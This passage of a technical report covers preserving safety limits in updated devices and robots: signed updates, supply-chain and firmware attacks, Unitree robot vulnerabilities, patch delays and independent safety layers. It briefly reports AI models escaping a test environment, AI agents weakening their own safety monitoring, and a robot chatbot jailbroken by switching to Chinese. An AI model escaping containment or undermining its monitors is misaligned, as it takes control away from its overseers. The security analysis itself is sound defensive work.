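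Each defence works only if programmers include it in the finished product. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which Kirk and colleagues attacked a reference version of Uptane on real hardware. Its defences worked against the attacks in the test plan, but freeze attacks became possible when the software lacked the expiry checks.

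### What the UniSUF proof covers

Hagen's team, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, formally verified another design, the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF). Its producer, a program on the carmaker's side, gathers the latest software from suppliers and packages it for one particular vehicle. Another program, the consumer, processes the package and installs each part on the right ECU.

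The team described the design in the language of ProVerif, a tool that checks whether any sequence of messages could break a security protocol. In their model, the attacker can read, change, delay and insert messages anywhere between the parts of the system, but cannot break the cryptography. Hagen and colleagues report that the design meets these requirements:

- The software and the keys for each update session stay secret.
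- The vehicle accepts only authentic software that nobody has altered.
- An attacker cannot return a vehicle to a version it had before.
- Each distribution file is unique to one update and works only on its intended vehicle.
- The steps of an update happen in the right order.

Another goal was that every update should eventually finish, whether it succeeds or fails. The paper's abstract lists this among the verified properties, but according to the text, it is supported by an argument about the design, not a machine-checked proof.

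The proof assumes that the vehicle leaves the factory with a genuine root certificate, on which all its later signature checks depend, and that all parts of the system have access to the correct time. It also assumes that message delays stay within a fixed limit, so it does not cover an attacker who permanently blocks a car's connection. Because the proof is about a model of the design, a programmer who builds UniSUF into a car could still leave out a check, as in the tests of Uptane.

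Uptane's history is a reason to want several independent analyses of any such design. According to Hagen and colleagues, Lorch and colleagues used two automated tools on Uptane in 2024, rediscovering all five known vulnerabilities and finding six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. UniSUF has had less scrutiny of this kind, and Kim Strandberg, who introduced it with colleagues in 2021, also co-authored the proof.

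If the suppliers' internal testing missed a broken speed limit, a correctly working update system would still deliver it intact to every car.

### cPGuard: a stolen key to the update server

In 2026, attackers hijacked the updates of two products that seem to have lacked some of the most basic of these protections. Both products run on ordinary computers, but a device that checks updates the same way would be vulnerable to the same attacks.

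cPGuard is a security program for web servers. On 2 November, an attacker uploaded eight fake versions to the storage from which customers' servers fetch their updates. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that about 2,950 servers installed a fake update over the next 70 minutes or more. They ran it as root, the account that can do anything on a Linux computer. It copied password hashes and access keys, and left behind a hidden way to control the server.

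The attacker had used a stolen access key for the update storage, and the program's maker does not yet know how the attacker got it. The maker detected the attack within 12 hours, according to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), and then sent out a clean version that removed the backdoor. By late that day, the company estimated that the attacker had retrieved 32 files, each from a different customer's server, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026).

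The storage key alone appears to have been enough to make customers' servers run the attacker's code. If so, cPGuard did not require updates to be signed with a separate key that the attacker lacked. That requirement would have stopped the attack, because the attacker could not have signed the fake updates. A version check would not have helped, since the fake updates had higher version numbers than the genuine one.

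The repair travelled over the same channel as the attack. Repairing devices this way is fast, but it works only if the malicious update leaves the updater intact. An attacker who wanted to keep robots' speed limits switched off could also switch off their updates, and technicians would then have to visit every robot.

### AOMEI: tampering for minutes at a time

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program that regularly contacts its maker's servers for updates and promotional messages. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly changed files on those servers and restored the originals within five to ten minutes. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that investigators had never before seen a supply-chain attack with such short periods of tampering.

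The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed windows of tampering, on 28 May, 16 July and 20 July, totalling 21 minutes. Investigators identified affected organisations in 11 countries. Copies of the program that contacted the server during these windows downloaded and ran a backdoor, while those that contacted it at other times received genuine files.

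The program compared the downloaded package with a checksum, a number for confirming that the download matched, but it took both the package's address and the checksum from one settings file. Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) explain in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the program never verified who had written that file, so the attackers could change both. The attackers ran their own content by using a second unsigned file, which controlled which downloaded content the program displayed. The encrypted connection to the server gave no protection because the altered files came from AOMEI's real servers.

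If AOMEI had signed its settings files and kept the signing key off those servers, the altered versions would have failed the signature check. The same applies to a robot's maps and settings. If the map contains the speed limits and the robot checks signatures only on programs, an attacker can raise every limit without changing any code.

The short windows also made the attack hard to notice. If 3,000 delivery robots each checked for updates once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window would reach about 21 of them. An engineer who inspected the server once an hour would have a one-in-six chance of seeing the altered file. Santharam and colleagues found the attack because security software on two customers' computers had recorded what ran there. Their company warned AOMEI in June. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*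 that AOMEI first said its software had been intercepted on the way to the customer, and that the attackers struck at least twice more.

### Firmware attacks on physical devices

Researchers and criminals have also replaced firmware remotely in physical equipment. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. A chip in the entertainment system could read messages on the car's internal network but could not send commands. The chip accepted new firmware without checking a signature, so they loaded a version that could send them. They could then disable the brakes at low speed, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

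A year later, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, replaced the firmware of the computer that protects a Tesla's internal network and then remotely applied the brakes while the car was moving. Tesla sent out a fix over the air within about ten days, before anyone is known to have used the flaw for harm, and began to require signatures on firmware for the car's components.

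In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also loaded malicious firmware onto converters that connected substation equipment to the control rooms. Operators could no longer close the circuit breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand.

In these cases, the attackers broke in by another route and then installed firmware, whereas the cPGuard attacker sent it through the manufacturer's own update service. The results still show that an attacker who breaks into a car's radio can gain control of its brakes if the firmware accepts unsigned replacements.

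### When a device needs its old software back

The version check that stops rollback attacks can also block a return to safer software. In November 2025, airlines returned their A320s to older software, which a strict version check would have prevented. If release 43 of a delivery robot's software breaks the robot's speed limit, the safest response may be to reinstall release 42 within the hour, but a robot that accepts only higher version numbers will reject it.

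Manufacturers can reduce this conflict by giving each release a security number, separate from its release number, that rises only when a release closes a serious security hole. If releases 40 to 42 all have security number 7, the robot can switch between them. If release 43 has security number 8, the robot can no longer return to those earlier releases once it has recorded the new number.

The robot could wait two weeks before recording the new number, which would leave time for problems to appear but would also let an attacker reinstall release 42 and exploit its security hole. The delay would help little with faults that take longer to find. Waymo, for example, needed more than two weeks after its broad release in September 2025 to trace the school-bus failures to their cause.

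Another solution is to restore the old behaviour in a new release. The manufacturer combines the driving code from release 42 with the security fix from release 43 and signs the result as release 44. Preparing and testing this fallback version before release 43 goes out would avoid building it in an emergency. This early work doubles some of the testing, so it makes most sense for updates that change how the device moves.

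Attackers can also use the version check to block genuine updates. In a fast-forward attack, someone who briefly controls the signing keys publishes a release with the highest possible version number. Every genuine update afterwards has a lower number, so devices reject it as a rollback. TUF handles this by letting the holders of the root keys replace the stolen keys and reset the version record for the files they signed. A device that stores its highest version in permanent fuses on a chip cannot reset it, which is a reason to limit how far one update can raise the number.

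### Signatures that have to last 15 years

A robot that leaves the factory in 2026 and lasts 15 years will still need updates in 2041. Many devices check update signatures using RSA or elliptic curves, two older kinds of cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key, which is stored in every device. The attacker could then sign software as the manufacturer without stealing the private key, so the company would have no theft to detect. Requiring signatures from two of three such keys would not help, because the attacker could derive all three.

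Manufacturers have more time to replace their signature algorithms than people who send secret messages have to replace their encryption, since an attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it years later. A forged signature is dangerous only if a device still accepts that kind of signature when the forgery becomes possible. But devices must use the old algorithm to check the update that introduces the new one, so that update must arrive before anyone can forge the old algorithm's signatures. The first program in secure boot is in read-only memory and can't be changed. If it supports only elliptic-curve signatures, no update can fully repair the device.

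By late 2026, manufacturers could choose from several completed standards for quantum-resistant signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved two hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, in 2020 and two more general methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in 2024. In 2022, the US National Security Agency called on suppliers of national security systems to start moving firmware signatures to quantum-resistant methods immediately and to use only those methods by 2030. Those dates do not bind companies that make delivery robots, but their chip suppliers may also serve customers who have to meet them.

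Hash-based signatures suit firmware because their security depends on little more than a good hash function. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. If the signer reuses the pair for another message, both numbers may become public, and anyone could then sign either bit.

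LMS combines many such one-time keys under one public key. The signer must never use a key twice, because reuse might allow a forgery. One standard setting provides 1,024 signatures. Monthly updates to five separate firmware files over 15 years would use 900 of them, while weekly updates would use 3,900 and need a larger setting. The manufacturer must also keep an exact record of used keys. Restoring the signing computer from an old backup could make it reuse a key.

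SLH-DSA does not need that record, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, and their security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These sizes hardly matter for a robot's main computer, but they can be a problem for a motor controller with a few dozen kilobytes of memory.

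A manufacturer that doesn't want to depend on a single algorithm can install two public keys at the factory, one for each kind of algorithm, and have the device require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms. This uses some memory and makes startup slightly slower, a small burden compared with replacing the processors in a fleet in 2038.

### What a valid signature proves

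A valid signature shows who approved the software, as long as nobody else has the key, but it does not show that the software is safe. SolarWinds signed its attackers' code, and the A320 software that regulators later prohibited had been an approved release.

Manufacturers can make the signature more informative by requiring specific checks before anyone signs. The delivery robot's maker could give one key to its developers and another to a separate safety team, and program the robots to accept only updates signed with both. The safety team would sign only after the final file had passed the tests of the 1.5 m/s limit. Each robot could then confirm that the safety team had approved its software, though the approval would be only as reliable as the tests.

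## How long do known security holes stay open in deployed devices?

A vulnerability stays open in a device until someone installs a patch, which may be months or years after the manufacturer learns of the flaw. Its history has five steps: a programmer introduces the flaw, someone discovers it, someone discloses it to the manufacturer or the public, the manufacturer releases a patch, and the owner or an automatic updater installs the patch. An attacker who finds the flaw could use it to break a safety constraint at any time before the patch is installed.

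Suppose the delivery robot's maker ships a flaw in January 2026. A researcher finds and reports it in March 2027, the patch comes out in June, and a particular robot installs it in August. That robot was vulnerable for 19 months, and somebody knew about the flaw for the last five. Attackers can learn where to look from a public disclosure, or from the patch itself by comparing the old software with the new. A robot that hasn't installed the patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

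### A Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree robots

In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of four Unitree robot models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) identifies them as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaw was in the service that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, notes that the models share firmware. An older Unitree robot, the Go1, contained an undocumented remote-access service.

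The robots also shared the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted them once could use them against the whole fleet. Sabouri (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that Boston Dynamics, by contrast, gives each Spot robot its own key.

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May, according to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). On 20 July, the company indicated that a fix might take years. The researchers published the flaw on 20 September, 129 days after their first message, while current firmware still contained it. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw, and it is unclear whether a later one did.

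The researchers warned that each infected robot could use the flaw to take over others within Bluetooth range. Malicious code could also stop a robot from installing new firmware. However, the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a working demonstration but classifies the attack as not automatable.

The feared outbreak does not seem to have happened. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes an earlier survey that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. An attacker has to get close to a robot, and few humanoids were in use. This protected owners more than any patch did, but the protection will weaken as robots become common.

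In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a G1 robot through Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme tested the attack's spread between only two robots in the same room. He warned that an attacker could disable collision detection on the roughly 40-kilogram robot.

Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the flaw on its own cloud servers within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000. The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware, and no firmware version had been confirmed to fix them when he published on 27 August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

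Devices with a widely discussed flaw can also contain others that no one has noticed. *CVE-2026-27509*, which the US National Vulnerability Database added in February 2026, describes a different flaw that lets someone on the same network run code on a Go2. It affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, among others. AHA! had tested versions 1.1.7 and 1.1.8 for the Bluetooth flaw in 2025, so robots with that firmware already had both flaws.

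### Nine flaws outside the AI model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the Go2 from its wireless connections down to its circuit board and found ten vulnerabilities, which they call the "Ten Deadly Sins". Five concern how the robot and its phone app connect to each other and to networks. These include the shared keys, exposed Wi-Fi passwords and a weak factory password that owners do not have to change.

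Another three security holes are in the phone app and the cloud accounts that link a robot to its owner, and could let a stranger send commands or take over ownership. Another is in a hardware port and lets someone with physical access copy or replace the firmware. A separate disclosure, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reports that Unitree's robots could not distinguish the company's firmware updates from altered ones.

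Only one of the ten flaws concerns the AI model. The robot's chatbot rejected inappropriate prompts in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe dialogue. Huang and colleagues suggest the same gap could lead to unsafe movements, although their example shows only speech.

The other nine matter more for a safety constraint because they let an attacker bypass the model. The delivery robot's planner may refuse a request to drive at full speed through a crowd. But an attacker who controls the operating system can run a program that switches off the speed check and commands 3 m/s from the motors, or can replace the planner with a model that never refuses. Even a planner that refused every harmful request would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to send it a request.

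Huang and colleagues conclude that a perfectly aligned model cannot make up for weak cryptography, weak authentication or unprotected hardware ports. Tests of a model's refusals therefore show little about a robot's safety once an attacker controls the software below it. The possible harm is considerable. A moving robot's energy is

E = ½mv²

so a 50-kilogram robot at 3 m/s carries 225 joules, which Sabouri considers enough to cause severe injury. At 1.5 m/s it would carry about 56 joules. An attacker who doubles the permitted speed quadruples the energy of a collision.

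### From a finished patch to a repaired fleet

Robot makers are often slow to produce patches. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, cites an earlier review that found that slow responses leave robots' flaws open for several years on average. Installing the patch then adds a further delay, and the best recent figures on that delay are for ordinary computers.

*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) reports figures that Verizon drew from more than a billion vulnerability records. The figures cover flaws that a US government catalogue lists as known to be used by attackers. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws that nobody had started to repair rose from 12% to 16%.

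The table compares these figures with the robot cases and two earlier repairs of connected cars. The car repairs show how quickly a fix can reach deployed devices, though the faults they corrected were not security holes.

| Case | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep power loss, 2025 | Change to the maker's servers | Within a week of the faulty update |
| Waymo school-bus fault, 2025 | New software in all 3,067 cars | 18 days after the decision to send it |
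| Exploited flaws in organisations' computers, 2025 | Full repair of 26% | Median of 43 days |
| Unitree G1 flaw, 2026, cloud part | Change to the maker's servers | About two months after the report |
| Unitree G1 flaw, 2026, firmware part | None confirmed | Still open about three months after discovery |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw, 2025 | None in the updates that AHA! checked | Still open 146 days after first contact |

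The manufacturer could repair its own servers without waiting for any owner. Waymo had a similar advantage because it owns its cars. When private owners must take their cars to a workshop, US manufacturers have historically repaired only about two-thirds of recalled vehicles within 18 months. Owners can also postpone over-the-air updates or leave their devices offline.

A few devices that never install a patch can account for most of the exposure. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robots has a flaw that takes 60 days to patch. On the day the patch comes out, 90% of the robots install it. The other 300 never connect and stay in use for five more years. The exposure, counted in robot-days, is

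3,000 × 60 = 180,000 before the patch

300 × 1,825 = 547,500 after it

The offline robots account for 75% of the total. Sending a technician to each one soon after the patch's release would remove most of the total, while halving the time it takes to produce the patch would cut it by only 12%.

The end of support has the same effect on a whole fleet at once. The average car on US roads is almost 13 years old. From December 2027, EU law will generally require at least five years of updates. If a robot works for 15 years but receives updates for only five, it will spend ten years without patches, and at one new serious flaw a year it would have ten permanent holes by the end of its working life. The update channel may also close before the manufacturer wants it to. When US mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their data connections.

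### Faster discovery and faster repair

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Sistany cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when told to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw, without being told to attack anything.

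AI also writes patches, and Sistany reports that research systems now produce plausible ones for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. A patch counts as plausible if it stops the original attack and the program still passes its existing tests, so it may still be faulty in ways the tests miss. The benchmarks contain only flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest to repair.

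Sistany argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Some of his evidence comes from the security company Qualys, which found that detected cases of known exploited flaws rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed a smaller share of cases than before, although the median time from detection to closure for those they closed stayed at nine days.

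A rough calculation shows how the backlog can grow even when organisations make more repairs. If Verizon's percentages applied to Qualys's cases, organisations would have completed about 112 million repairs in the first year and 137 million in the second, an increase of 22%. But unfinished repairs would have more than doubled, from 183 million to 390 million, because detections grew faster than repairs.

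These figures show that repair is falling behind, but not that AI caused it. They cover organisations that install other companies' patches, and Sistany acknowledges that no comparable figures exist for the manufacturers that write them. He makes a stronger claim that AI-written patches cannot close the gap while most of the work is in steps other than writing the patch. Engineers also have to work out what else a change affects, test for regressions, adapt the patch to older versions and wait for customers to install it. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of this work, and accepts that his claim would fail if writing the patch turned out to be the largest part.

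The claim is probably right for car controllers. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel et al., 2026) reports that safety standards often require months of revalidation after an update. If a fix takes three days to write and 90 days to validate, an AI model that writes it instantly shortens the process by about 3%. AI would help more by speeding up validation. Sistany suggests using it to predict regressions and adapt patches to older versions.

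The Unitree cases only partly fit the argument. In 2026, the company fixed its servers sooner than its firmware, which is consistent with Sistany's account. But IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree had stopped answering the researchers by July 2025. Writing patches faster would not have helped while the company was ignoring the people who reported the flaw, so a manufacturer's unwillingness to respond can itself delay a fix.

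Sistany also argues that the flaws left over are worse than average, because organisations tend to fix the easiest ones first. The harder ones are often mistakes in the basic design, which many other parts depend on. For example, Unitree's robots shared keys, and replacing them probably means giving every robot a new key and changing the phone app and cloud service to match.

Early discovery can still make a device safer. If a manufacturer finds 100 flaws in a robot before selling it and fixes 60, the robot ships with 40 of them instead of 100. The benefit depends on how many other flaws remain. If the code contains thousands, fixing 60 hardly lowers an attacker's chance of finding one. The security researcher Eric Rescorla raised this objection in 2004. A small program that checks a robot's speed may contain only a handful of flaws, so AI searches should help more there than in a large operating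 system.

US policy allows some known flaws to stay open. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws but let them leave the least dangerous until the next scheduled major upgrade. A device that never gets a major upgrade could keep such a flaw for as long as it is in use.

### Why safety-critical devices wait

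An office computer can restart overnight to install a patch, and a failed update usually wastes some of its owner's time. A car's brake controller is riskier to update, because an interrupted update can leave it unusable if it has no spare memory slot. Some controllers, such as the one that monitors an electric car's battery, also have to keep running when the car is off. Liu and colleagues note that over-the-air updates still cannot reach every controller in a car, especially those deep in its systems.

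Waiting to install a patch can be safer when the installation carries its own risk. In 2017, the medical company Abbott released firmware to close a security hole in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Doctors had to install it in person, and the Food and Drug Administration put the risk that the update would completely disable a pacemaker at 0.003%. That would mean about 14 failures if every device were updated, while there were no known attacks on patients' pacemakers. Installing the patch immediately was therefore not clearly the right choice for patients whose hearts depended on the device.

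Owners can sometimes reduce the danger while they wait for a patch. In IEEE Spectrum's article, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. A robot maker could also lower its robots' top speed until the patch is ready. These measures take away useful functions, and the flaw can be exploited again as soon as someone turns Bluetooth back on.

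### Patching a controller while it runs

Liu and colleagues, who include researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch, developed a method called Patchlings that repairs a car controller without erasing its program or restarting it. It works in four steps:

1. Before the car leaves the factory, a tool adds a small placeholder to each function in the controller's source code. A function is a section of a program that does one job.
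2. To fix a flaw, the manufacturer sends a short piece of code. The controller writes it into an empty part of its memory and leaves the original program unchanged.
3. When the program next reaches the flawed function, the placeholder runs the new code, either before the old function or instead of it.
4. The patch applies only to the tasks that the manufacturer chooses. Other tasks that use the same function still run the old code, so engineers should not need to test them again.

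A patch adds code that takes time to run, which could make a brake respond late. Patchlings reserves spare time in each task before any patch exists. For example, if a task needs at most 300 microseconds (millionths of a second), the manufacturer might reserve another 50. Without a patch, the controller waits for all 50. If a patch needs 20, the controller waits for the remaining 30, so the task still takes at most 350 microseconds. This works only if engineers have measured the longest running times correctly and the patches fit within the reserve.

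Liu's team tested the method on a circuit board with a type of processor common in cars, using two small operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr. The method patched seven known vulnerabilities. The firmware grew by 6% to 7%, and calling a patch added less than 4 microseconds. The patched functions ran 3% to 288% slower than with ordinary fixes, though the largest slowdown was only from about 1.6 to 6 microseconds.

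In another test, the board ran a simulated brake task with a 500-microsecond deadline while it installed a patch for a less urgent task. The brake task never missed its deadline. Writing the patch blocked the memory for at most about 69 microseconds at a time. Erasing memory in the conventional way would have blocked it for about 5,900 microseconds, nearly 12 times the deadline.

These results show that a controller can accept a patch without delaying a critical task. The team measured speed and memory use but not the time that engineers and certifiers need, so the results do not show how many months of validation a manufacturer would save. The team did not test the method in a real car, and the method has no safety certification. Patching only some tasks also leaves any other task that can trigger the same flaw vulnerable.

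A manufacturer can replace a bad patch with an empty one, but that does not reverse any changes the bad patch made to stored data. The method also requires placeholders in the firmware, so the manufacturer would first have to send new firmware to cars already on the road through the slow process that Liu's team wanted to avoid.

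## Does a separate safety layer keep the constraint when the main software fails?

A device may run faulty or vulnerable software for months before a fix arrives. To enforce a safety constraint during that time, engineers can put it in a separate component that can block or replace the main software's commands. The component should be small enough to check thoroughly, sometimes by proof, and engineers should rarely need to change it.

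Putting a constraint in a separate component helps it persist because most updates don't change that component's code. If each update has a 0.5% risk of breaking the delivery robot's speed limit, the limit has a 55% chance of surviving 120 monthly updates. If the limit is in a separate component that engineers change only five times in those ten years, the chance is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%. This assumes that updates to the main software cannot weaken the component, but some can. For example, an update that raises the robot's top speed can make the speed check's zone too short.

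### Relays, safety controllers and Simplex

The simplest separate layers contain no software. A classic safety relay, which can connect an emergency-stop button to a machine's power supply, works like this:

1. Pressing the button opens two separate circuits.
2. Each circuit had been holding an electrically operated switch closed. Without current, both switches spring open.
3. The motor's power passes through both switches in turn, so the motor stops if either one opens.
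4. Before the machine can restart, the relay checks that both switches really opened.

The second switch and the check are there because metal contacts can weld together after many uses. With only one switch, the machine could keep running even while someone pressed the button. Independent circuits also protected patients from the software faults in the Therac-20.

A chemical plant may have hundreds of limits, too many to wire one by one, so many plants use a safety controller, a computer used only to detect dangerous conditions and shut the process down. According to ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a report from the US government's security team for industrial equipment, these controllers often have several main processors, monitor themselves for anomalies and detect faulty inputs and outputs. If the pressure in a tank passes its limit, the controller moves the valves to a safe position, whatever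 the main control computer commands. Independent assessors can certify such a controller against standards like IEC 61508.

The Simplex architecture pairs complex software with a simple backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Its original uses included testing new controllers and updating the software of running systems, so it is well suited to handling faulty updates. According to Crenshaw (2008), who summarises a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, the system combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the high-performance one.

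On the delivery robot, the navigation code could be the high-performance controller, with straight-line braking as the backup:

1. The navigation code proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor calculates whether the robot could still brake in time after following that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still work. A robot moving at 3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², needs 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 metres to stop, so switching 2 metres from a wall would be too late.

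Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to self-driving cars. The main software detects obstacles with machine learning. The safety layer uses a simpler geometric method and data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. An earlier proof guarantees that this method will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The layer will then detect a half-metre obstacle up to 20 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 46 km/h. For obstacles only 30 centimetres high, the detection distance falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 30 km/h. The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, but not a pedestrian crossing the road.

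### When both layers fail together

A backup adds little if it fails when the main software does. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately, all from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

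Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two of them.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

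Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single application, and that using several versions might still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to write. But versions written by the same AI model could also share mistakes.

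A safety layer should do better than a second version of the main program, because it does a different and simpler job. A speed check does not plan routes, so it cannot repeat a route-planning error. The two layers may still share a sensor, a battery or a wrong wheel-size setting. Engineers estimate the effect with a common-cause formula. Suppose each layer fails on a fraction p of demands, which are the occasions when it has to act, and a fraction β of those failures disable both layers. The chance that both fail on a given demand is

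βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. If each layer fails once in 1,000 demands and 5% of failures are shared, this gives

0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 times in 100,000, compared with once in a million for independent layers. In a fleet of 3,000 robots that each meet ten demands a day, both layers would fail about 1.5 times a day instead of once every 33 days. A third layer with the same shared weaknesses would hardly help, since it would reduce only the second term. Lowering β to 1% would cut the total to about 1.1 in 100,000.

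Designers can lower β by controlling what the safety layer receives from the main software. Bansal and colleagues prove that their safety layer can use the main software's lane boundaries without weakening its guarantee against missed obstacles, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. When the layer knows the lane boundaries, the car responds to an obstacle in the next lane by releasing the accelerator instead of braking hard. But the layer must not use the output of an earlier stage that also feeds the main obstacle detector, because one mistake there could make both the layer and the main software miss the same obstacle.

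### An attack on a safety controller

Separation alone does not protect a safety layer from tampering. In June and August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against a petrochemical plant's safety controllers. They moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to the safety system, then altered the firmware running in the controllers' memory. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

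The controllers had a physical key switch that blocked reprogramming unless someone turned it to "program". According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the switch was in that position during the attack, and the safety system was on the plant's operations network, against standard practice.

The harm was limited partly because the malware contained bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed exposed the attackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the fault triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns, and that the attackers wanted the safety system to look normal while it no longer protected the plant. The system was well designed to shut down after a fault, but it was lucky for the plant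 that the malware caused one.

The rest of the plant was also working. ICS-CERT explains that a safety controller does not run the process, so disabling it does not make a process that is working normally dangerous. To cause an accident, the attackers would also have had to disturb the process or wait for something else to go wrong. Similarly, if someone disables the delivery robot's speed check, the robot still slows near people as long as its navigation code works.

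The FBI advises plants to isolate safety systems from other networks, audit the physical keys and sound an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. A robot maker can follow the same principle by storing the speed limit where the planner and navigation code have no permission to change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is another reason not to let software change the constraints placed on it.

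### What run-time monitors catch and miss

A run-time monitor checks a device's behaviour while it operates. Monitors for AI-controlled robots often have to judge complicated scenes, so many of them use machine learning too. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, describe one for robot arms:

1. The robot's AI model proposes a short sequence of movements, lasting about a second.
2. The part of the model that predicts video generates images of the likely result.
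3. A small separate network uses these images, the current camera views and the planned commands to estimate the risk.
4. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot carries out the movements. Otherwise it backs away a short distance, and the model makes a new proposal.

On a physical arm, the monitor reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 staged runs. It raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without obstacles, and the robot's success at ordinary tasks barely changed. In simulation, it cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% on tasks from its training, but only from 29.8% to 17.3% on new ones. An update that teaches the robot a new task may therefore require a new monitor too, which would remove much of the benefit of a safety layer that rarely changes. The monitor also depends on the robot's video predictions, so an error in those predictions could affect both the robot and the monitor.

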